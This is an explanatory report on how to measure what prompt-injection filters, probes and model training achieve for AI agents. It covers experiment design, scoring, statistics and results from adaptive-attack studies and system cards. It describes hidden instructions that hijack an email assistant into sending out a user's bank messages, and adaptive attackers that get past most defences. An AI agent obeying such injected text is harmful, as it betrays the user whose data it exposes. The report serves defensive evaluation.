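The same doubt applies to Marsh's follow-up study, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which reports that companies that rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. It isn't obvious how rehearsing a response would prevent a breach. Marsh says that planning encourages good security elsewhere, but companies with good security may simply be more likely to rehearse.

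That study also ranked training and phishing tests above response planning. This doesn't strictly conflict with the result of the San Diego trial, though the two seem at odds. Marsh compared companies with and without such programmes, while the trial compared a training page with an error page. The trial is much stronger evidence on whether the page itself helps.

Claims data also become less informative as more companies adopt a control, because fewer companies without it are left for comparison. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption of endpoint detection and response, software that watches computers for signs of an attack, rose from 82% to 91% of companies in two years. Marsh's analysts therefore compared how widely companies used it. Each additional 25% of a company's workstations and laptops covered was associated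 with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach.

### Combining the studies

Woods and Seymour gathered 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that related controls to security outcomes at real organisations. The studies measured 128 variables in ways too different to average, so the review looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach) came first, and installing security updates quickly came second. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes a similar effort at Indiana University, where researchers collected systematic studies to design a security assessment for local governments.

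None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial of the kind used in medicine. Woods and Seymour still think a correlation is a reasonable guide when it recurs across studies and has a sound technical explanation. This seems right for the two leading controls, since an attacker can't use a service that is switched off or a flaw that someone has fixed. The size of the benefit is less certain. Administrators who update quickly probably do other things well too, and if all 18 studies share this bias, they can agree with one another and still overestimate the benefit.

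A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies that used MFA for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data together scored 1.44, equivalent to about 31% fewer claims. Woods and Seymour note that this was the weakest result of the eleven controls tested. They suggest that companies apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. A study of Google accounts partly supports the second explanation, because MFA tied to a user's device stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks but only 76% of targeted ones. The studies also count different things. An attacker who fails to get into one account can try another, or enter the company by a route that involves no login, and only the company-level figure includes those losses. Similarly, a test of only the email assistant's recipient list would miss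 thefts by other routes.

### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a company pays people to break into its own systems. A single success shows that a route exists in the company's actual configuration. The company learns much less about how often attacks would succeed, because testers choose routes that look promising, work for a limited time, and may stop once they are in.

When testers fail to break a control, the result is harder to interpret, because the control may be strong or the testers may have run out of time. In the San Diego trial, 9.7% of employees clicked on a fake email in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. A company that tested its staff only once would have badly underestimated how many of them a persistent attacker could get to click.

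The choice of attacks can also make a control look too good. Woods and Seymour discuss a study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls. The study's researchers drew 200 known software flaws at random and found that 137 could affect at least one of four imaginary companies. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. But the researchers assumed that the companies installed updates promptly. They also sampled flaws at random, whereas real attackers use only about 5% of known flaws, presumably the ones that work.

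### What carries over to agents

Trials are much easier to run with agents than with employees. The owner of the email assistant can give it the same inbox and the same hidden instructions a thousand times with the filter on and a thousand times with it off, clearing its memory after each run. Employees remember the emails they've seen, so UC San Diego Health needed thousands of people in each group and eight months for its trial. The owner can also copy the assistant's settings exactly, whereas "using MFA" meant something different at every company in the claims data.

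Tests of AI agents also produce better records. Marsh McLennan had a yes or no answer for each control and, sometimes, an insurance claim. A test harness can log every message the assistant read and every tool it called, so when an attempted theft fails, the tester can see whether the filter caught the message, the model didn't follow it, or the recipient list blocked the reply.

Learning from real losses will be harder. Claims accumulate slowly, and technology changes in the meantime. By the time Marsh McLennan published its analysis in 2023, newer products had replaced one of the security tools near the top of its ranking. A developer can replace the model inside an agent within months, so many claims would involve agents that no longer exist. Losses are also rare. If its claim rate matched At-Bay's, an insurer with 10,000 customers would see about 12 claims a year, and only some would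 involve an agent. To learn anything about approval gates from those claims, the insurer would also need to know which agents had one switched on. For now, most evidence about controls on agents has to come from experiments. Recorded incidents are mainly useful for checking whether the experiments use the same attacks as criminals.

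## How can the effect of a control on an agent be measured?

The basic experiment is to run an agent on the same tasks and attacks with a control on and with it off, keeping everything else the same. Researchers often leave out this comparison. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of attacks on coding agents, none of which switched the agents' built-in security settings on and off. Without the off run, researchers can't tell whether a low attack success rate is due to the control, the model's own resistance to attacks, or weak attacks.

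### Setting up the test

The tester starts by stating the threat. For the email assistant, it might be a stranger who wants the user's bank messages and can send the user email, but can't see the assistant's instructions or change its settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying what counts as a successful attack, what range of goals attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. The paper is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, but the advice applies equally well to injections.

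The attacker's access matters too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who can see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only its final answers. The stranger may see even less, because the assistant's summary goes to the user. But a stranger who has an account with the same assistant can practise on it first, so a tester shouldn't assume that the stranger doesn't know how it responds.

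The tester then keeps the model version, the standing prompt, the tools and all the other controls the same. If the provider updates the model between the runs with the control off and the runs with it on, the comparison measures the effect of the update as well as the control, so it helps to mix the two kinds of run in random order. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the inbox and the assistant's memory.

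The tasks should resemble what the owner uses the assistant for, and some should contain no attack. The tester also has to check that the attacks reach the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts never did. The software inserted a text only if the description of its location matched one of four exact phrases, but it counted every case as an attack. A filter tested this way could be credited with stopping attacks that never took place.

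An attack can also spoil the task it is hidden in. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) found that some of its injections overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay, so the agent would fail even if it ignored the attacker. Some of the benchmark's checks were also too strict. Fixing both problems raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed while under attack from 61% to 72%.

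### Scoring what happened

The best evidence that an attack succeeded is that the change the attacker wanted has happened. For the email assistant, the tester can look in the outside mailbox for the bank messages. For other attacks, the tester can check whether a file has disappeared or money has left an account.

Some benchmarks count an attack as successful if the agent calls the tool that the attacker wanted it to call. This counts harmless runs as successful attacks when the user's own task needs the same tool. For example, an assistant that ignores the attacker's hidden instructions and sends the reply its user asked for would count as hijacked. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs in two ways. Checking only the tool's name gave an attack success rate of 21.7%, while checking what the agent did with the tool gave 1.2%.

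A second model can also read the record of a run and judge whether the attack succeeded. A model judge can handle cases that a fixed check can't, but it can be fooled, for example when an agent refuses in words and makes the forbidden call anyway. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, first checks the final state of the phone and uses a judge only for runs that that check leaves unclear. A human expert agreed with the judge in 70 of 76 such cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected text before it stopped.

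Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single attempt:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge mistakes for successes)

Suppose a control lowers the true attack success rate from 40% to 10%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of successful attacks and 90% of failed ones. The measured rates would be 42% and 18%. The control removes 75% of the successful attacks, but it would appear to remove only 57%. A tester who has checked the judge against human labels can estimate the true rate from the measured one.

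### Definitions

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted |
| Absolute reduction | ASR with the control off − ASR with it on |
| Relative reduction | 1 − (ASR on ÷ ASR off) |
| Miss rate | Dangerous items the control lets through ÷ all dangerous items |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless items the control blocks ÷ all harmless items |
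| Utility loss | Share of legitimate tasks completed with the control off − share completed with it on |

The "items" are whatever the control examines, such as messages for a filter or actions for an approval gate.

A control's miss rate usually differs from the attack success rate. If a filter misses 25% of malicious messages and the model would obey 40% of them without the filter, then 10% of attacks succeed (0.25 × 0.40). This assumes that the messages the filter misses are as persuasive as the rest, on average.

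Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend measuring an agent's utility both with and without attacks. When a control stops an attack, the agent may still finish the user's task or may stop altogether, and only measuring utility under attack can show which happened.

Measuring a control's effect on utility also requires a run with the control off. In Shaw's test of a recent OpenAI model, the agent failed 6 of 52 harmless tasks (11.5%) when a second model reviewed its tool calls and 4 (7.7%) with no control at all, a difference of only two tasks.

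The tester should also record how much time and money the control takes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that a set of attack tests took 8,417 seconds with CaMeL, which runs the user's request as a restricted program, and 3,348 seconds with their own filters.

### From success rates to losses

An owner cares about losses more than rates, and the expected loss over a year is a sum over all the threats to the system:

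expected loss = sum over threats of (attempts × probability of success × harm per success)

Different controls change different terms.

| Control on the email assistant | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Accepting mail only from known senders | Attempts |
| Filter on incoming mail, or training the model to ignore injected commands | Probability of success |
| Approval gate on outgoing mail | Probability of success, for attacks that need to send mail |
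| List of allowed recipients | Probability of success, for theft by email but not by image link |
| Access to one mail folder instead of the whole inbox | Harm per success |

The sum has to treat threats separately because their harms differ so much. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (NIST, January 2025) reports early experiments by the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one attack, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In another, it emailed out the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand. The average success rate over five such attacks was 57%, but this average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom attack. A control that blocked only the harmless email would lower the average but prevent almost no loss.

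### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks on the email assistant without a filter, and 40 succeed. The tester runs another 100 with the filter, and 10 succeed. The absolute reduction in the success rate is 30 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 75%.

These numbers would vary if the tester repeated the experiment with new attacks, so they need a confidence interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual textbook interval is often too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. For a single rate they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval for an observed rate p in n attacks is:

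[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 31% to 50% without the filter and 6% to 17% with it. For the difference between two rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval and mention a method by Newcombe as a sound alternative that is harder to implement. Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals:

lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

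upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the filter, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of each Wilson interval. The absolute reduction is between 18 and 41 percentage points. The relative reduction is between 53% and 87%, using a standard approximation for the ratio of two rates. The filter almost certainly works against these attacks, but the tester can't tell whether it stops about half of those that would otherwise succeed or nearly nine in ten.

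If the tester used the same 100 attacks in both conditions, a paired analysis would usually give a narrower interval. It uses only the attacks whose result changed. If 31 attacks succeeded only without the filter and one succeeded only with it, the interval would be about 21 to 39 points.

Suppose the filter also blocks one harmless message per user per day. If each user receives 100 messages a day, the false-alarm rate is only 1%, but a company with 1,000 users and 250 working days a year would have 250,000 false alarms a year. If finding and releasing each message takes two minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour, the false alarms would cost about $333,000 a year.

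If the company faces 1,000 injection attempts a year, the filter prevents about 300 thefts. At $500 per theft, this saves $150,000, less than half the cost of the false alarms, so the company would be better off without the filter. The filter pays for itself only if a theft costs more than about $1,100 ($800 to $1,800, given the uncertainty about the reduction). If users could release a message in ten seconds, the false alarms would cost only about $28,000, and the filter would pay for itself even at $500 per theft.

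The owner can often adjust this balance, because many filters give each item a score and block those above a threshold. Shaw recommends choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms within a stated limit instead of accepting the default. At its default setting, the reviewing model in Shaw's test blocked 6% of legitimate tool calls and missed the only attack that got as far as a harmful call.

### When no attack succeeds

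If all n independent attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The textbook interval is misleading here because its width is zero when the observed rate is 0%.

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that the attacks' success rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 attacks without a success. The bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

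Comparing controls with a small test is difficult when the model already resists most attacks. In Shaw's test, one of 43 attacks succeeded with no control, and none succeeded when the agent could use only the tools its task seemed to need. The Wilson intervals for the success rates were 0.4% to 12.1% and 0% to 8.2%, so the test couldn't show whether the restriction helped. By the sample-size formula used for phishing trials, a tester would need about 3,100 attacks in each condition to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 2% to 1%.

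### Repeating the same attack

Running 30 scenarios 100 times each produces fewer than 3,000 independent attacks, because runs of one scenario share the same email, task and hidden instructions. In the extreme case, the attack in each scenario either always succeeds or always fails, and runs after the first add no information.

A common approximation for the effective number of independent runs is:

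effective number = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten scenarios, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent runs. In experiments with language models playing games, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compared Wilson intervals with intervals that accounted for the grouping of trials. For individual models, the grouped intervals were typically about four times as wide. With a fixed budget, adding scenarios is therefore usually better than adding repeats.

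Repeats are still useful for estimating how likely an attacker who keeps trying is to succeed. If each attempt on a scenario has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a filter cuts the success rate per attempt from 40% to 10%, a 75% relative reduction, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts falls only from practically 100% to 93%. The filter might therefore make very little difference against a stranger who can send 25 emails.

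This calculation assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. The table shows how much this assumption matters by comparing three invented agents, each with a 10% success rate on a single attempt.

| How vulnerability is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% | 93% |
| Half have a 20% chance, half have none | 10% | 45% | 50% |
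| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

CAISI's results show that some attacks were much less likely to succeed than others. When the team tried each of its five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of many attempts from a few by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates of different harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. In the same study,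 one jailbreak method succeeded less often than another on a single attempt but more often by the fifteenth. A ranking of controls could reverse in the same way, so testers should report how many attempts they allowed.

### Static, adaptive and held-out tests

In a static test, the tester chooses a fixed set of attacks before examining the control. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, and a control that fails one has an important flaw. Passing is much weaker evidence of how well the control works, because real attackers can change their approach when an attack fails.

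In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the control, for example by trying an injection, looking at the result and rewriting the text. This can make attacks much more successful. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

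The team developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks and tested them on the rest. This made the 81% more credible, because the team couldn't have tailored the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

A held-out test uses cases that the control's developers never saw. Developers who repeatedly adjust a filter until it does well on a public benchmark may end up with a filter that recognises little beyond the benchmark's phrases. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has begun to offer sealed testing for AI models in general, using blind datasets and starting with image analysis. A held-out test can still be static, because attacks that are new to the developers may not be adapted to the control.

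Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should give an adaptive attacker knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power, because the test is meant to show whether the defence works, not how long it takes to break. This is the right standard when a developer claims that a control is robust. But an owner estimating next year's losses also needs to know how much effort an attack takes, since a control that raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $10,000 would deter many thieves. Testers can serve both purposes by reporting the attack success rate at several levels of effort.

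Almost any imperfect system will fail at least once if it is attacked enough times. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. If they spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000. Even if each attempt independently had only a 1 in 6,000 chance of success, a model would have had about a 96% chance of being hijacked at least once. The number of successful attempts is therefore more useful than whether any succeeded, and NIST reports that this number differed sharply between models.

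### Why rates from different tests don't compare

A buyer can reasonably choose a filter advertised with a 5% attack success rate over one with 15% only if the two tests measured the same thing. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a meaningful comparison requires that the underlying quantities be comparable and that each test measure its own quantity accurately.

Their main example of a comparison that fails the first condition is a jailbreak study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the older method had one try. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The new method might still be better, but readers can't tell from these two rates.

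Papers also define a successful attack differently. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a measure that counts a malicious record as a success once it enters an agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on it. Agent Security Bench gave the agent the attacker's tools even when the agent hadn't selected them, and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%, with no change to the agent's defences.

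Errors by a model judge can violate the second condition even when two tests use the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate, 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each system, but it counts more failed attacks as successes for one and misses more successful attacks for the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system. In an on/off comparison, this means checking the judge's errors separately with and without the control, because a control that changes how an agent words its answers could also change how often the judge is wrong.

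The choice of benchmark can change which system looks safest. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed about the ranking. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no better than chance. This doesn't prove that any of the benchmarks is faulty, because they covered three different kinds of risk, and a model that resists injected instructions may still carry out a harmful request from its own user. A buyer therefore can't substitute a good score on one kind of risk for a test of another.

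To compare the two filters, the buyer would have to run both on the same agent, with the same tasks, attacks, number of attempts and scoring, and include a run with no filter. If the attacks are adaptive, the attacker should tailor them to each filter separately, so the attack texts would differ, but the attacker's budget should be the same for both.

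## How much do filters and model training reduce prompt injection?

Few published tests of guardrails meet all of those conditions. Many report only the attack success rate with the guardrail on, using attacks written before the guardrail existed. Guardrails usually do very well against such attacks, but most do badly once the attacker can adapt. Some recent tests with and without a filter show that a good one can stop about four in five attempts even by a strong attacker, but an attacker who can keep trying will usually get through.

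### How guardrails are meant to work

The simplest guardrails are changes to the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model which to concentrate on. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the email assistant, the harness would add "summarise my new mail" again below the stranger's message, making the model less likely to lose track of its task. These changes take almost no effort or compute, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the untrusted text.

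Classifiers that screen incoming text are usually small language models that developers have trained further on a mix of harmless text and known injections. A company can add a classifier without changing the agent's own model, which matters if the company rents that model.

A developer who controls the model can instead train it to ignore embedded instructions. The developer generates many injections, plants them in documents and tool results, and adjusts the model until it carries on with the user's task. Developers hope that a model trained on varied attacks will also resist new ones.

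A less common method tests whether the untrusted text has already taken control of the agent. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences of these kinds in a study released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security in 2026. Some targeted jailbreaks and the others prompt injection, and most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited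 flaws in the scoring.

The researchers tested the two prompting defences on AgentDojo with both fixed and adaptive attacks. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attacks in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the automated search.

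| Defence | Kind | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

If 95% of attacks succeed despite a defence, it can have stopped at most the other 5%. For PIGuard, the maximum is 29%. But an attack counts as a success here if a long search eventually found something that worked, so the rates don't show how much harder the defences made the search. The attackers could also see the classifiers' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email normally couldn't.

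Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each of the 12 defences on the benchmark its developers had used, and they warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable. PIGuard's lower figure therefore doesn't show that it is the best of the 12.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but we can't tell which defence is stronger without knowing how many attacks were attempted. As a group, the contestants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A developer who ran only the automated search would have overestimated the defences, although 500 people working on the same problem are a much stronger opponent than most email users will ever face.

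Earlier the same year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently over 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, 2025). Both studies are more useful for judging evaluations than for judging particular products. If nearly every defence stops almost all fixed attacks but fails against adaptive ones, the fact that a defence stops fixed attacks can't help a buyer tell whether it is good.

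### The effect of letting the attacker try again

Part of the gap arises because attackers can keep trying. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack one another in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacking model could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded by round 15 |
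|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising at round 15. Learning from failures seems to matter more than the number of tries. In a separate test on three scenarios, with a limit of 15 tries, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none of 36 when they couldn't.

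Jain and colleagues also tested a prompting defence by running attacks with and without an added paragraph that told the defender to prefer the main task's context when later additions contradict it. Across six scenarios, the paragraph reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, a relative reduction of 36%. The effect varied so much between scenarios that this average would tell the owner of an assistant that holds passwords little. When the defender had to decide whether to accept a scientific paper, successes fell from 13 of 45 to none. When it had to keep a password secret, they stayed at 18 of 45.

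This prompting defence did better than those in the study by Nasr and colleagues, probably in part because the attackers had only 15 tries. The contests were also simpler than an agent's real work, because the defenders wrote answers but could not call tools. The attackers were language models that sometimes refused to attack.

### Late-2026 models against fixed attacks

Researchers tested many published defences on older models, and newer models resist the same fixed attacks better without any added defence. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a fixed attack succeeded in 4.1% of AgentDojo scenarios against Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and in 10.4% against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Other researchers, using a different setup, had reported 30.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

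Human-written attacks make a harder fixed test. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people wrote in its public competitions, choosing ones that tended to work on more than one model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports that attacks on that model had a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, the best had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. The comparison excludes models that the contestants had targeted, so none of the attacks were tailored to the models in it.

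The Claude models ran without filters designed for prompt injection, so their low rates probably owe a lot to training, though it is hard to say how much. Testers can measure a filter's effect by switching it off, but to measure the effect of one part of training, they would need a second version of the model trained the same way without that part. Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect, because developers change many things between releases.

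*INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across a range of models. They succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, but the researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

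Failure rates also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, as the stranger's email does.

### The same models against attackers that adapt

Anthropic also reports tests with its injection probes on and off. These probes are filters that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. For these tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran the attacker unchanged on newer models, with 200 attempts at each scenario. A second version of the attacker was trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models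 could reason before answering.

| Model | First attacker, probes off | First attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

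Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by 80% on Opus 5 and by 77% on Fable 5.1. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios on Opus 5, and on Fable 5.1 the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The probes would therefore do little to stop an attacker who has 200 attempts and needs only one success to steal the mail.

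On Sonnet 5, the probes prevented only 19% of the stronger attacker's successes, possibly because Sonnet 5 already resisted the more obvious attacks and the probes also tended to miss the rest. A filter's benefit on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its benefit on another.

In the coding test, changing only the attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 without probes from under 3% to over 90%. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The coding test doesn't contradict that result, since it covers different tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that resists every attack in one test will do so in others.

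Fable 5.1's figures include requests answered by an older model, usually Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers flags a request as involving a sensitive subject such as hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, the older model answered about 64% of requests. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so those requests aren't a fair sample. The 56.87% is more relevant to customers, because the product they use includes the diversion.

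Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact task and they risk being detected with each attempt. But the test may overstate how well the probes work, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier models and then left it unchanged. An attacker trained specifically to evade the probes might do better.

The quality of the filter also matters, so customers can't judge a product's protection only by whether it has one. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards therefore reduced successful attacks by 5%, and the improved ones by more than 80%.

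The strongest recent evidence that training alone isn't enough comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents and gave it up to 320 queries to the target in each of 100 scenarios. They turned off the defences outside the Gemini models, so the test mainly measured the models' own resistance. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust, yet the attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. It succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99% against each of three open-weight models. By contrast, the attacks from Gray Swan's competition have a success rate below 1% against recent Gemini models.

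In these scenarios the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a model's ability to ignore embedded instructions from its ability to recognise danger. A model that obeys an injected request to log someone's heart rate might well refuse one to send out bank messages, so the success rates may overstate how often attacks aimed at theft would succeed.

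### The case for imperfect guardrails

Defenders of guardrails can accept all these results and still argue that a guardrail is useful if it makes attacks take more effort, stops those not tailored to the target, and alerts the owner to the rest.

The probes made attacks take more attempts in tests, which gives some support to the first claim. On Opus 5, the first attacker needed about 37 attempts per success without probes and about 256 with them. That could deter a thief who has to prepare each attempt by hand. The stronger attacker's attempts per success rose by a similar proportion, from 1.1 to 5.5, but that is still a small obstacle.

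Attackers also need better tools against resistant models. When Kurakin and colleagues replaced their best attacking model with weaker ones, success against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries fell from 13% to about 3% or less. Attackers who train their own models face a further difficulty, described in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), because an attacking model that fails every time gets no signal to learn from. The researchers overcame this by training it against less robust models first, and the resulting attacker also worked on models it had not encountered in training. Resistant models therefore do increase the effort an attack takes, but an attacker can do some of that work once and reuse it against many victims. None of these tests measures the effort in money or working hours, which an owner would need to know to judge whether a theft was still profitable.

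The second claim, about untargeted attacks, has the best support. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but still say that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. The low success rate of fixed attacks on current models also supports the claim. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, they worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%.

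The 67% weakens this defence of guardrails, because a mass mailing doesn't have to be crude. A stranger can practise on their own account until an attack works, then send it to thousands of users. Anthropic notes that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it. How much a guardrail helps against mass mailings therefore depends on how many attackers prepare this way, which benchmark tests can't measure.

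**Detection.** The third claim could make the biggest difference. In the earlier example, a filter that caught 75% of malicious messages still left a stranger with a 10% chance of success per message, or 93% over 25 messages. Now suppose the owner blocks the stranger for good after the first message that the filter catches. The stranger has to succeed before that happens:

chance of ever succeeding = chance of success per attempt ÷ (chance of success per attempt + chance of being caught per attempt)

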